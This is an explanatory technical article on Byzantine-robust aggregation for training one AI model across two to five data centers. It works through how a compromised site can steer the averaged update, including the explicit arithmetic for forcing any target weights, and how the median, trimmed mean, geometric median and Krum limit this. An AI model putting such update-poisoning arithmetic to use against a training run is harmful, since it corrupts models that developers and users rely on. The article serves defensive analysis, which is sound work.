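# Byzantine-robust aggregation in training runs that span two to five sites

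## How a model is trained at several sites, and how one site can corrupt it

Byzantine-robust aggregation is a family of methods for combining results from several computers when some of them may return false results. In machine learning, the results are proposed changes to a model, and the usual method is to average them. Researchers designed most of the robust alternatives for large numbers of participants, but a company that trains one AI model in several data centers at once has only two to five. If the sites are of equal size, each supplies between a fifth and a half of the average. Companies split a run this way mostly because one location cannot supply enough power and floor space. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives this reason for linking the company's own data centers.

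Here, a *site* is a single data center or tightly linked campus that holds a full copy of the model and that an attacker could take over as a whole.

### Gradients and averages

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. To train it, a computer runs the model on a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted that text (the loss), and computes the gradient. The gradient is a second list that gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the weights lowers the loss a little. For example, if a model has a single weight w and the loss is (w − 3)², the best value of w is 3. At w = 5 the gradient is 4, and subtracting one tenth of it moves w to 4.6. Real training repeats this step with billions of weights.

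In data-parallel training across data centers, as described in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, each site computes a gradient on its own share of the batch of text. The sites exchange these gradients and all apply the same combined result, so their copies of the model stay identical. When the sites differ in size, the combined result is a weighted average. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) gives the example of a campus with 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do the computing) and another with 75,000. The smaller campus takes a batch about three quarters as large, and its gradient gets correspondingly less weight.

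Thousands of chips inside each site first do the same averaging among themselves. NVIDIA, whose software many laboratories use for this, describes three stages: chips within a data center add up their gradients, the data centers exchange the sums, and each data center sends the total back to its chips. Each site therefore contributes one vector per step, called its *update*. The function that combines all the updates into one is the *aggregation rule*.

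### Merging only every H steps

A gradient has one entry per weight, and in ordinary data-parallel training it has to be sent between sites at every step. Epoch AI calculates that a business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second, with a delay of 100 milliseconds, can send gradients in under a second only for models with at most 560 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. Developers can either lay dedicated fiber between the sites or have the sites communicate less.

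DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, takes the second route. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, sets out the original method before extending it. All n sites start from the same weights θ(t − H). Each then trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data, with an ordinary optimizer, and arrives at its own weights θᵢ(t). What it sends is the difference, called the outer gradient:

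Δᵢ = θ(t − H) − θᵢ(t)

The method averages these and treats the average as if it were a gradient:

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

θ(t) = OuterOpt(θ(t − H), Δ)

The difference is the old weights minus the new ones, so that subtracting it moves the weights in the same direction as the site's training did. If OuterOpt simply subtracts Δ, the result is the average of the sites' weights. In the DiLoCo experiments, Nesterov momentum, which carries part of each earlier update into later ones, produced much better models.

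Total traffic falls by a factor of H. In Google's simulations with eight data centers, the newer variant needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism. That variant also splits the model into 24 fragments. A central coordinator merges one fragment per step, so each fragment is merged every 24 steps.

The change mostly helps an attacker. There are fewer merges to tamper with, but each outer gradient represents many training steps, and momentum carries the effect of a false one into later rounds.

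### How many sites real runs use

A few organizations have published the number of sites they used. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Douillard (2026) announced in April that Google had trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization would have allowed. The benchmark comparisons in the accompanying paper stop at 9 billion parameters and mostly use eight "learners", groups of chips that train independently and need not be at eight different sites.

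NVIDIA trained a larger model, the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 340B, at two sites, with 3,072 GPUs split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. The data centers are about 1,000 km apart, with a measured round trip of 21 milliseconds, and together they trained at over 96% of the speed of a single data center. NVIDIA's figures cover speed but not the finished model's quality, so the run seems more like a throughput test than an effort to build a product.

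According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore have built a prototype by training separately on their own restricted data, then exchanging and averaging weights after each phase. The laboratories deliberately use different data, so their honest updates will also differ, which makes a false one harder to detect.

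On flagship models the companies say less.

- **Google** wrote in *Gemini* (2023) that it trained Gemini Ultra in "multiple datacenters", with data parallelism between large groups of chips. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a similar arrangement with pods of 8,960 chips, again across "multiple datacenters" and without a number. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) adds that the 2.5 run achieved 93% goodput, the share of its capacity that went into useful progress.
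- **OpenAI's** chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said of GPT-4.5 that the computing power it needed "was not available as part of one cluster". The remark comes from a company video, which the annotated notes in *GPT 4.5* transcribe. Two clusters can share a data center, so this falls a little short of a multi-site run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on governance, nonetheless lists GPT-4.5 as one, and notes that the distances are not public.
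- **Microsoft** has connected its data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta by dedicated fiber. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* a manager describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". The company is describing a capability there, and names no finished model that it trained across both.
- **Meta** used more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings for Llama 4, as Li, Golden and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleAcross Explorer*, report from inside the company. The links between those buildings were at the short end of the range the paper considers.

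Nearby buildings may share administrators and a network. An attacker who gets into one has then probably got into all of them, so they would count as a single site. Google goes further with its Virgo network and means to treat an entire campus as one system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*.

The rest is inference by outside analysts. Epoch AI thinks the Gemini 2.5 data centers were neighboring buildings. In 2024, Patel and colleagues used construction and power data to infer Google's plans, and expected it to connect four campuses in Iowa and Nebraska, three of them about 15 miles apart and the fourth about 50 miles away. Epoch AI also found that a ten-gigawatt training project spread over 23 sites would be feasible, but this was a thought experiment, and it expects companies to prefer one big campus for as long as they can get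 the power. A range of two to five sites fits the published counts and the analysts' estimates, though nobody outside the companies can confirm it for the flagship models.

### The sites must hold comparable copies

Robust aggregation compares updates, so it needs honest participants' updates to resemble one another. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the aggregation rule Krum, makes this requirement precise by assuming that each honest update is an independent random draw from the same distribution, centered on the true gradient. Data-parallel sites that train on text from a common shuffled pool come close to meeting this requirement.

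Pipeline parallelism splits the model itself between sites, with the first layers of the network at one site and the later layers at another. The first site passes intermediate results forward, and the second passes gradients back. Neither repeats any of the other's work, so there are no parallel updates for an aggregation rule to compare.

The best layout depends partly on the network between sites. Meta used data parallelism between buildings because it tolerates slow links, and Li and colleagues find that this suits dense models, which use every weight for every prediction. In mixture-of-experts models, which route each piece of text through only a few of many sub-networks, the volume of gradients grows with the number of sub-networks, and splitting the model by layers works better. Earlier work at Microsoft and in universities also recommended splitting by layers for distant sites. So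 the condition may not hold for some of the largest models, for reasons unrelated to security.

Meta's production layout departs less obviously from what the robust aggregation rules assume. It uses fully sharded data parallelism, which splits the weights across all the chips, so each building fetches part of the model from the others during training. The buildings still compute gradients in parallel, but the design implies that a compromised building could send the others false weights, and comparing gradients would not protect against this. The hybrid version that Li and colleagues also consider keeps a complete copy of the model in each building and sends only gradients between buildings, which is much closer to what the rules assume.

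### Byzantine sites and two kinds of attacker

In the literature, *n* is the number of participants whose updates are merged, and *f* is the number that may be *Byzantine*, a term from distributed computing for participants that may send anything. Blanchard and colleagues assume that Byzantine participants know the aggregation rule, see the honest updates before choosing their own, and can cooperate. They also assume that the machine merging the updates is reliable.

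A site can corrupt the model by accident. Processors occasionally return wrong results without an error message, a fault known as silent data corruption, and Google expected such events to affect the training of Gemini Ultra every week or two. Patel and colleagues note that only some of these events show up as sudden spikes in the size of the gradient. Because chips inside a site also combine their gradients by plain addition, one faulty chip can spoil the whole site's update.

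Deliberate attacks come from one of two positions.

A *link attacker* can alter traffic between sites but controls no site and holds no site's keys. This could be someone with access to the fiber or network equipment along the route. DiLoCo-style training gives such an attacker somewhat more opportunity, because it needs only modest bandwidth and so lets a company use existing internet connections instead of a private line. A *site attacker* controls a site, including its computation and keys, whether through stolen administrator credentials, tampered software or an insider.

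Without authentication, the machine that merges the updates cannot tell whether a corrupt update was sent by a Byzantine site or altered on its way from an honest one. Authentication lets the machine reject an update altered in transit, but it does not stop a site attacker, who can sign a false update with genuine keys.

### One site is enough to set the average

Suppose three sites are training the one-weight model, and the two honest ones send 2 and 4. Their average, the *honest mean*, is 3. The attacker at the third site would like the overall average to be −10, and so sends −36:

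(2 + 4 − 36) / 3 = −10

The attacker can reach any other target the same way. With n sites, he multiplies the target by n and subtracts the sum of the honest updates. For a real model, he does this separately for each of the billions of entries in the update.

An update of −36 is easy to spot next to a 2 and a 4. A patient attacker might send 1.5 instead, which looks ordinary and lowers the average only from 3 to 2.5. It follows from arithmetic that to shift the average of n sites by δ, one site has to send an update nδ away from the honest mean. The attacker therefore needs a smaller deviation when there are fewer participants, 2δ with two sites compared with 1,000δ with a thousand.

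The attacker does not need to know the honest updates exactly. If his estimate of their sum is off by some amount, the average misses his target by that amount divided by n.

Blanchard and colleagues proved the general statement in 2017. Their lemma covers every rule of the form

F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ

where the V's are the updates and the λ's are fixed weights, none of them zero. A single Byzantine participant can make F equal any vector U. If it is the last in the list, it sends

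Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

and everything else cancels. Weighting the sites by size is therefore no defense, since a smaller λₙ only means that the attacker sends a larger vector. Setting λₙ to zero would work, as the paper points out, but whoever does that must already know which participant is the bad one.

If DiLoCo's outer step just subtracts the average, a site attacker can choose all of the model's weights at a single merge. He sets U to the difference between the weights he wants and the current ones, then applies the formula. This result also comes from arithmetic, not an experiment. The lemma doesn't strictly apply to Google's newer variant, because it averages the lengths and directions of the outer gradients separately. But the average length is still an ordinary average, so one site can increase it without limit.

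### A few sites are not a small crowd

Much of the work on robust rules has developed alongside federated learning, in which the data stay with their owners, such as hospitals or phone users, and only updates are sent. There can be dozens or thousands of participants. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) names Google's version of federated learning as a motivating application and proposes a rule that relies on having many machines. The server sorts the machines into groups, averages the updates within each group, and then takes the geometric median of the group averages, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Averaging reduces the noise in honest machines' updates, and the median limits the damage from groups that contain a bad machine. With three sites, each group would hold a single site, so there would be no averaging to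 reduce the noise.

The three national laboratories also call their project federated learning, so readers can't infer much about n from the name alone. As n falls, one bad participant makes up a larger share of the total, from 0.1% when n is 1,000 to 20% when n is five and 50% when n is two.

A company can't escape this by having smaller units submit their own updates. Google's pods, for instance, outnumber its data centers, but an attacker who takes over a site takes over every pod in it. With two sites of ten pods each, n = 20 and f = 10, so half the pods are still compromised.

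## How many sites it takes to outvote a compromised one

### Two sites cannot settle a disagreement

Suppose a run has two sites, A and B, one of which is compromised, and the coordinator (the machine that merges the updates) receives 3 from A and −17 from B. The correct result is the honest site's update, which is 3 if B is compromised and −17 if A is. The coordinator receives the same two numbers in either case, so it cannot tell which result is correct.

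If two sites send updates of 3 and −17 and either one could be compromised, any aggregation rule that treats the sites alike will be wrong by at least 10 in one of the two cases. Ordinary averaging gives −7, the midpoint, which keeps the worst error to 10. That error is half the distance between the updates, and it has no upper limit because the attacker chooses the distance.

The coordinator could always follow A instead, but that assumes nobody can break into A, and it fails if somebody does. Getting around the limit requires outside information, such as past updates or a small trusted dataset. For example, an operator who knows from earlier rounds that updates rarely exceed 5 would have a better reason to doubt the −17.

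The argument extends to any number of sites. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, let n − f sites send 0 and the other f send 1. If the sites that sent 1 are the bad ones, every honest update is 0 and the rule has to output 0. But if n is 2f or less, there are at most f zeros, so the bad sites could have sent all of them. Every honest update would then be 1, and the rule would have to output 1. A guarantee is therefore possible only if

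n > 2f

Tolerating one bad site requires at least three sites in total, and tolerating two requires at least five. Four sites are not enough to tolerate two bad ones, because the updates could be 0, 0, 1 and 1, and there would be no way to tell which pair was honest. Allouah and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the limit applies to training as a whole, so a better algorithm around the merging step would not remove it.

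### Detecting an error takes fewer sites than correcting it

Two sites are still enough to detect an error. If A and B compute the gradient of the same batch from the same weights, with software that gives identical results at both, their updates should match. A mismatch shows that at least one site is wrong. If a third site repeats the batch, two of the three updates will agree, and the coordinator can keep that value and continue training.

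If at most f sites are compromised, f + 1 sites that repeat each other's work can detect an error, because at least one of them is honest. Recovering the correct value takes 2f + 1 sites. Four sites, two of them compromised, can therefore detect an error but can't determine which pair is correct.

In an ordinary data-parallel run, each site processes its own share of the batch, so honest updates always differ somewhat and the coordinator needs a threshold for how much difference to accept. If two sites refuse to merge updates that are more than τ apart, an attacker who stays within τ goes undetected but can move the average at most τ/2 away from the honest update. Having both sites process the same data would remove this slack, but it would halve the amount of data the run gets through.

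After an alarm, the operator of a two-site run has to stop training, go back to a saved copy of the model and find the compromised site some other way. Detection may protect the model, but the attacker can delay the run by setting off alarms whenever he likes.

### How close a rule can get to the honest mean

When honest updates differ, even a majority of honest sites leaves some error. Researchers measure it with the robustness coefficient κ. In the definition that Allouah and colleagues introduced, a rule has coefficient κ if

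‖F − m‖² ≤ κ · V

for all possible updates and for every group of n − f sites that might be the honest ones. F is the rule's output and m is the average of the group's updates. V is their variance, the average squared distance from m, which is the honest spread. The coordinator doesn't know which group is honest, so the bound has to hold for all of them at once.

A smaller κ is better, but any number above a valid κ also satisfies the definition, which makes rules awkward to compare. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a rule's coefficient as the largest value that the ratio ‖F − m‖² / V can reach, so that each rule has exactly one.

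No rule can bring κ down to zero. Suppose one of three sites may be bad, and they send 0, 0 and 1.

- If the third site is bad, both honest updates are 0. Their variance is 0, so the bound allows no error and the rule has to output 0.
- If the first site is bad, the honest updates are 0 and 1, with a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/4. The inputs haven't changed, so the output is still 0, and the squared error is (0 − 1/2)² = 1/4.

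If the first site is the bad one, the squared error equals the variance, so κ must be at least 1. The attacker causes this error by sending 0, which matches one honest site's value and makes the other honest site look like the outlier.

For general n and f, take n − f zeros and f ones. The rule has to output 0, in case the ones are false. But f of the zeros may be false instead, which leaves n − 2f honest zeros and f honest ones. Their mean is f/(n − f) and their variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². Dividing the squared error by the variance gives

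κ ≥ f / (n − 2f)

Allouah and colleagues proved that this floor holds for every possible aggregation rule. The table lists the floor for two to five sites, and the last column gives its square root, which is a distance.

| Sites (n) | Bad sites (f) | Updates that force the floor | Floor of κ | Worst-case error, in honest standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0, 1 | none: no finite κ exists | unlimited |
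| 3 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | at least 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | at least 0.71 |
| 5 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1/3 | at least 0.58 |
| 5 | 2 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | at least 1.41 |

κ = 1 means the output may miss the honest mean by one standard deviation of the honest updates. Two honest updates each lie exactly that far from their own mean, so the best possible guarantee with three sites is no better than picking one honest site's update and ignoring the other. The attacker can cancel the benefit of having a second honest site, but he can't send the model wherever he wants, as he can with plain averaging. Actual rules, such as Krum and the median, have their own coefficients, often well above the floor.

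κ also limits the damage over a whole run. Allouah and colleagues consider plain gradient descent in which each site computes the gradient on all of its own data, and let G² be an upper limit on the honest spread of those gradients. Training aims for a point where the average honest gradient is zero. After T steps, the squared length of that gradient is at most 4κG² plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Training for longer removes the shrinking term but not the 4κG².

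Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, prove a similar bound for sites that take many local steps between merges. Their method resembles DiLoCo without the outer momentum. The lasting error in their bound is 90κG², though the large constant probably reflects the proof more than the error in real runs. In both bounds, the lasting error depends on G. Sites that draw text from a common shuffled pool should have a small G, but the three national laboratories, which train on deliberately different data, would have a larger one.

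### Racks in the same building are not separate voters

A larger n would lower the floor if f stayed the same. But, as with Google's pods, letting every rack of computers submit its own update multiplies the bad voters along with the good ones. With r racks at each site, the floor is

rf / (rn − 2rf) = f / (n − 2f)

Dividing sites this way becomes dangerous if the operator chooses f as though racks failed one at a time. The trimmed mean, for example, discards the largest and smallest few values in each coordinate and averages the rest. Suppose three sites have ten racks each, and the operator has the rule discard five of the 30 values at each end. If an attacker controls one site and its ten racks all send the same enormous number X, five of the 20 remaining values are X, which gives X a quarter of the weight in the average.

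Separate updates from each rack do help against silent data corruption, because a robust rule inside the site can discard a faulty rack's update before it reaches the site's total.

*Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (2019) defines a fail-prone set as a largest possible group of processes that may fail together. All the racks at one site belong to the same fail-prone set. Distant sites can also share one, for example if they run the same management software or accept the same administrator's password.

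### When some sites can fall together

A single number f can't express such a pattern. *Complete Characterization of Adversaries Tolerable in Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Hirt and Maurer, 1997) used a more general description called an adversary structure, which lists every group of participants that the attacker might control at the same time. The paper is about secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result from private inputs. According to *Multiparty computation unconditionally secure against Q^2 adversary structures*, it extended results that had required fewer than half of the participants to be bad. Its condition is that no two groups on the list together include every participant.

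The role-swapping argument shows that robust aggregation needs the same condition. Suppose two groups, Y and Z, together include all the sites. Let every site in Y send 1 and every other site send 0. If Y is bad, all the honest updates are 0. If Z is bad, all the honest sites are in Y, so all the honest updates are 1. The coordinator receives the same updates either way.

If no two groups together cover all the sites, the coordinator can use the following rule. For each group on the list, it takes the sites outside the group as a candidate for the honest set. It then averages the updates from the candidate set whose largest distance between any two updates is smallest. That set shares at least one site with the honest set, so the output's distance from the honest mean is at most twice the largest distance between two honest updates. This argument and the one before it are short derivations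 for the aggregation problem, not results from Hirt and Maurer's paper.

Suppose there are four sites, A to D, and A and B share administrators. An attacker might compromise A and B together, C alone, or D alone. Protection is possible because no two of these groups cover all four sites, even though counting sites individually gives n = 4 and f = 2, which violates n > 2f. A and B in effect share one vote, so there are three voters. If D closes, the groups {A, B} and {C} cover all three remaining sites, and the operator has no protection.

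Hirt and Tschudi argue in *Efficient General-Adversary Multi-Party Computation* that such lists capture real requirements better than a simple threshold, particularly when there are few participants. Five sites have only 32 possible subsets, so an operator could write out the list by hand. The usual objection is length, because natural lists can grow exponentially with the number of parties, as Hirt (2016) notes in *Compact Adversary Structures*.

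The correspondence between thresholds and lists also holds for other problems. *Multivalued Consensus* (2026) covers five tasks in which computers must agree with one another. Where such a task requires fewer than n/d bad participants, the general condition is that no d of the listed groups together include every participant. Some forms of agreement require n > 3f, which is stricter than the limit for aggregation.

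### Sites of unequal size

Sites also do different shares of the computing. Suppose A does 50%, B 30% and C 20%. Plain averaging would weight their updates by these shares, and a robust rule can do the same.

Dahan and Levy (2025), in *Weight for Robustness*, developed weighted versions of several rules. They designed them mainly for asynchronous training, where fast machines send more updates than slow ones, but they also suggest using the weights for synchronous training with unequal batches. Their guarantees require λ, the bad sites' share of the total weight, to be below one half. The bounds for their weighted medians contain λ/(1 − 2λ), which grows without limit as λ approaches one half. This is the floor f/(n − 2f) with the bad sites' share of the weight in place of their share of the sites.

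Site A has exactly half of the weight, which is the excluded value. To find the weighted median, the coordinator sorts the updates and adds up their weights from the lowest update until the total passes half. If the total lands on exactly half, the coordinator averages the update it has reached and the next one up. Suppose B and C are honest and send 2 and 4, while A sends −36. A's update comes first and brings the total to exactly half, so the result is (−36 + 2)/2 = −17. A can move the result as far as it likes by sending a more extreme number. With 51% of the weight, A would decide the result alone.

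The smaller sites have much less power. If B is compromised, and A and C send 2 and 4, the weighted median stays between 2 and 3 whatever B sends. Dahan and Levy also propose a weighted form of trimming. It starts from a robust center such as the weighted median, keeps the nearest updates until they make up a share 1 − λ of the weight, and averages those. With λ = 0.3 and an update of −36 from B, it keeps A and C in full and returns (50 × 2 + 20 × 4)/70, or about 2.57, which is the weighted mean of the honest updates. B would do more harm by sending an update closer to the honest ones.

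It may still be possible to defend against a large site. Tolerating any bad group with up to half of the weight means tolerating A alone and also B and C together, and those two groups include all three sites. An operator who expects only one intrusion at a time needs to tolerate only A, B or C alone, and no two of those cover all three sites. The operator can then give each site one vote and use the ordinary median, which works even if A is bad. With three sites, the weighted median is identical to the ordinary one whenever every share is below half, because the lowest update always has less than half of the weight and the lowest two together always have more.

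Equal votes waste some of A's work, since its larger batch gives a more precise gradient. If the noise variance of each site's gradient is inversely proportional to its batch size, an equally weighted average has about 15% more noise variance than one weighted 50, 30 and 20.

In Dahan and Levy's experiments on image classification, the weighted rules were consistently more accurate than the unweighted ones. In one setup, eight of the 17 workers were Byzantine but sent only 30% or 40% of the updates. Weighting suits that situation because it reduces the Byzantine workers' influence from nearly half to their share of the updates. If an attacker had broken into a company's largest site, weighting would instead increase the attacker's influence.

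### Choosing f without knowing it

Most robust rules need a value for f, the number of bad sites, in advance, but nobody can know the true number. Chen and colleagues write f̂ for the number that a rule guards against and work out what happens when f̂ is wrong.

If f̂ is too low, the rule may give no protection. With five sites and f̂ = 1, a trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values. If two bad sites both send an enormous value X, one copy remains among the three values being averaged and contributes X/3 to the output. Chen and colleagues prove that training can diverge in such cases even on very simple loss functions.

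If f̂ is too high, the rule remains safe but becomes less accurate than it could have been. The floor rises to

κ ≥ f̂ / (n − f − f̂)

where f is the true number. The updates 0, 0 and 1 show why. If all three sites are honest, their mean is 1/3 and their variance is 2/9. A rule that guards against one bad site still has to output 0, in case the 1 is false. Its squared error is 1/9, half of the variance, so κ is at least 1/2 although nobody has attacked anything.

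With so few sites, it's possible to list every useful choice. The values below follow from the formula by arithmetic.

| Sites | Guarded against (f̂) | Floor of κ with no bad site | With one | With two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | no guarantee |
| 4 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | no guarantee |
| 5 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | no guarantee |
| 5 | 2 | 2/3 | 1 | 2 |

Chen and colleagues tested the trimmed mean with 16 participants training an image classifier on ten classes, where guessing would score 10%. When four participants sent random noise and the honest ones had similar data, accuracy was 25.7% with f̂ = 3, 75.8% with the correct f̂ = 4, and 74.0% with f̂ = 7. Overestimating the number of attackers reduced accuracy far more when the participants' data differed strongly. In that case, with no attackers, accuracy dropped from 65.6% under plain averaging to 43.4% with f̂ = 7. Random noise is a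 crude attack, and 16 participants are many more than five, but with similar data, underestimating the number of attackers reduced accuracy more than overestimating it, which agrees with the theory.

With three or four sites, the only useful setting is f̂ = 1, because f̂ = 0 gives no protection and n > 2f rules out anything higher. With five, the operator can choose 1 or 2. If only one site turns out to be bad, choosing 2 raises the floor from 1/3 to 1, the same as for three sites, so the two additional sites protect against a second intrusion but don't improve accuracy. An operator who is worried about one particular pair, such as two sites under the same administrators, could instead merge that pair's updates into a single vote. That leaves four voters, at most one of them bad, and a floor of 1/2.

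## The main rules worked through for three, four and five sites

No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), and many rules have a much higher one. Bareilles and colleagues list the exact κ of the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median as an open problem. With one bad site among three, four or five, elementary algebra gives most of the values. The exact values of κ in this section were derived that way and are not published findings. They assume f = 1 unless stated otherwise. Published bounds appear with their authors' names.

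This section applies every rule to the same example. Honest sites A and B send 2 and 4, and compromised site C sends 1. The four-site version adds an honest site D, which sends 8. The five-site version keeps D and adds an honest site E, which sends 10. The means of the honest values for three, four and five sites are 3, 4.67 and 6.

Plain averaging gives 2.33, 3.75 and 5, which is closer to the honest mean than any of the robust rules will get. C's false update is mild, so it moves the average only a little. If C sends −36 instead, the five-site average drops to −2.4, while the median stays at 4. Robust rules are somewhat less accurate against mild attacks, but they limit the damage from extreme ones.

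### Coordinate-wise median

For each weight, the coordinator sorts the n values and takes the middle one, or usually the average of the middle two when the number of sites is even. The example gives 2, 3 and 4.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyzed this rule for machines that draw their data from one distribution. The rule works with three or more sites. As Blanchard and colleagues note, when n > 2f the median always lies between values that honest participants sent. With two sites, the median is the average of the two values.

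The coordinator treats each weight separately, so the result can be an update that no site sent. If A, B and C send (2, 9), (4, 5) and (1, 7), the median is (2, 7), which takes its first value from A and its second from C. *SpectralKrum* (2025) objects to all rules of this type because an attacker can send a vector that looks ordinary in every coordinate but whose many small deviations add up to a large one.

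The squared error and the honest variance are both sums over the weights, so Allouah and colleagues could prove that a κ which holds for a single number also holds for vectors of any length. We therefore only need to work out κ for one weight. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) instead uses a linear criterion, and its bound for the median grows with the square root of the number of weights. For ten billion weights that is a factor of 100,000, which can't be compared with κ.

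With three sites, the attacker can at worst make the median equal to one of the two honest values. Each honest value is one standard deviation from the mean of the two, so κ = 1.

With five sites, suppose the honest ones send 0, 0, 1 and 1, and C sends something below 0. The median is 0, the honest mean is 1/2 and the variance is 1/4, so the squared error equals the variance. The ratio of squared error to variance can't be any higher than this. When C sends the lowest value, the median is the second-lowest honest value. If that value is D below the honest mean, the lowest honest value is at least D below the mean too, and the other two must together be at least 2D above the mean to balance them. The variance is therefore at least D², so κ = 1, the same as with three sites.

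With four sites, κ is 1/2 if the coordinator averages the two middle values. Some software returns the lower of the two instead, which raises κ to 2. For example, if the honest sites send 0, 1 and 1 and C sends −1, that software returns 0, and the squared error is twice the variance of the honest values.

### Trimmed mean

If x₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍ₙ₎ are the sorted values for one weight, the trimmed mean that removes f of them at each end is

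F = (x₍f₊₁₎ + … + x₍ₙ₋f₎) / (n − 2f)

With f = 1, the trimmed mean keeps one value out of three, two out of four and three out of five. With three or four sites it is therefore the same as the median, giving 2 for three sites and 3 for four. With five sites it discards the 1 and the 10 and returns (2 + 4 + 8)/3, or 4.67. The rule requires n > 2f so that at least one value is left after trimming. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) states that the number of values trimmed at each end must be at least f.

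The exact κ follows in a few steps.

1. If C lowers its value, the trimmed mean falls or stays the same, and if C raises it, the trimmed mean rises or stays the same. The largest errors therefore occur when C's value is at one end. Take the bottom.
2. The rule discards C's value and the highest honest value, then averages the other n − 2 honest values.
3. Let the discarded honest value lie D above the honest mean. The remaining honest values must then average D/(n − 2) below the mean, so the squared error is D²/(n − 2)².
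4. The honest variance is smallest when the remaining values are all equal, in which case it is D²/(n − 2).

Dividing the squared error by the smallest possible variance gives

κ = 1 / (n − 2)

This is exactly the floor for f = 1, so with one bad site, no rule has a better worst case than the trimmed mean at any n. With three sites the trimmed mean is the median, so no rule has a better κ than the median of three numbers.

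The two rules differ at five sites, where the trimmed mean has κ = 1/3 and the median has κ = 1. On the median's worst-case updates (0, 0, 1 and 1, with C below them), the trimmed mean returns 1/3, and its squared error is one ninth of the variance. The trimmed mean's worst case is 0, 0, 0 and 1, again with C below them. It then discards the 1 and returns 0, although the honest mean is 1/4.

If two of the five sites may be bad, the trimmed mean has to discard two values at each end, which leaves the median. If both attackers send values below the three honest ones, the median is the lowest honest value. When that value is D below the honest mean, the variance of the honest values is at least D²/2. The squared error D² is therefore at most twice the variance, so κ = 2. This is again the floor, so the median is the best possible rule for f = 2.

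### Geometric median

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. For a single weight it is the ordinary median, so the example gives 2 for three sites and 4 for five. For four sites, any point between 2 and 4 minimizes the total distance, and the midpoint is 3.

In more than one dimension, the geometric median is like the resting point of a knot pulled by n strings, one toward each update. Every string pulls with the same force, regardless of its length, and the knot rests where the forces cancel. An attacker can choose the direction of one string but can't make it pull harder by sending a larger vector.

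In the worst arrangement, k of the honest updates sit together at one point and pull the knot toward them, while the other honest updates sit at the knot. C and the sites at the knot can hold it in place as long as k is at most n/2. The honest mean lies between the two groups, and the squared error is k/(n − 1 − k) times the variance. The largest possible k is 1 with three sites and 2 with four or five, so κ is 1 for three sites, 2 for four and 1 for five. An argument from the balance of forces and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard bound on sums of products, shows that no other arrangement is worse.

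The geometric median does worse with four sites than with three. Suppose three honest sites send (0, 0), (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and C sends (−1, 0). The first honest update lies inside the triangle formed by the other three points, so it is the geometric median. The honest mean is (0.67, 0) and the trimmed mean returns (0.5, 0), so the geometric median's error is four times the trimmed mean's. If all four points were exactly on a line, every point between the middle two would be an equally good geometric median, and a coordinator could choose the midpoint. In real updates with many weights the points never lie on a line, so small sideways differences determine the answer.

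Allouah and colleagues prove that the rule has a finite κ whenever n > 2f, so it needs three sites.

### Krum

Krum returns one of the updates it received. Each update gets a score, the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 closest neighbors, and the lowest score wins. With five sites and f = 1 there are two neighbors:

| Site | Update | Two closest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 and 4 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
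| B | 4 | 2 and 1 | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| C | 1 | 2 and 4 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| D | 8 | 10 and 4 | 4 + 16 = 20 |
| E | 10 | 8 and 4 | 4 + 36 = 40 |

Krum returns A's 2. C was not chosen, but it influenced the choice, since its update at 1 gave A a close neighbor.

Blanchard and colleagues proved their guarantee for n > 2f + 2, which means at least five sites for one bad one. They proved that the average output points in roughly the same direction as the true gradient, which is a different property from the one κ measures. The guarantee also requires the true gradient to be longer than η times the standard deviation of one honest site's gradient, where η depends on n and f. With f = 1, η is √18, or about 4.2, for five sites, and the formula divides by zero for four. A larger batch at each site makes the condition easier to meet, but as training approaches a flat region, the gradient shrinks and the guarantee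 no longer holds.

The coordinator can still run Krum with fewer sites. With four, each update has one neighbor, so the two closest updates, A and C in the example, always tie for the lowest score. With three, the number of neighbors is 3 − 1 − 2 = 0, so every score is zero and all three updates tie. Krum as originally published breaks ties by choosing the site with the smallest identifier, so with three sites it always returns site A's update. If A is the compromised site, the attacker controls every step of the run, and κ is infinite.

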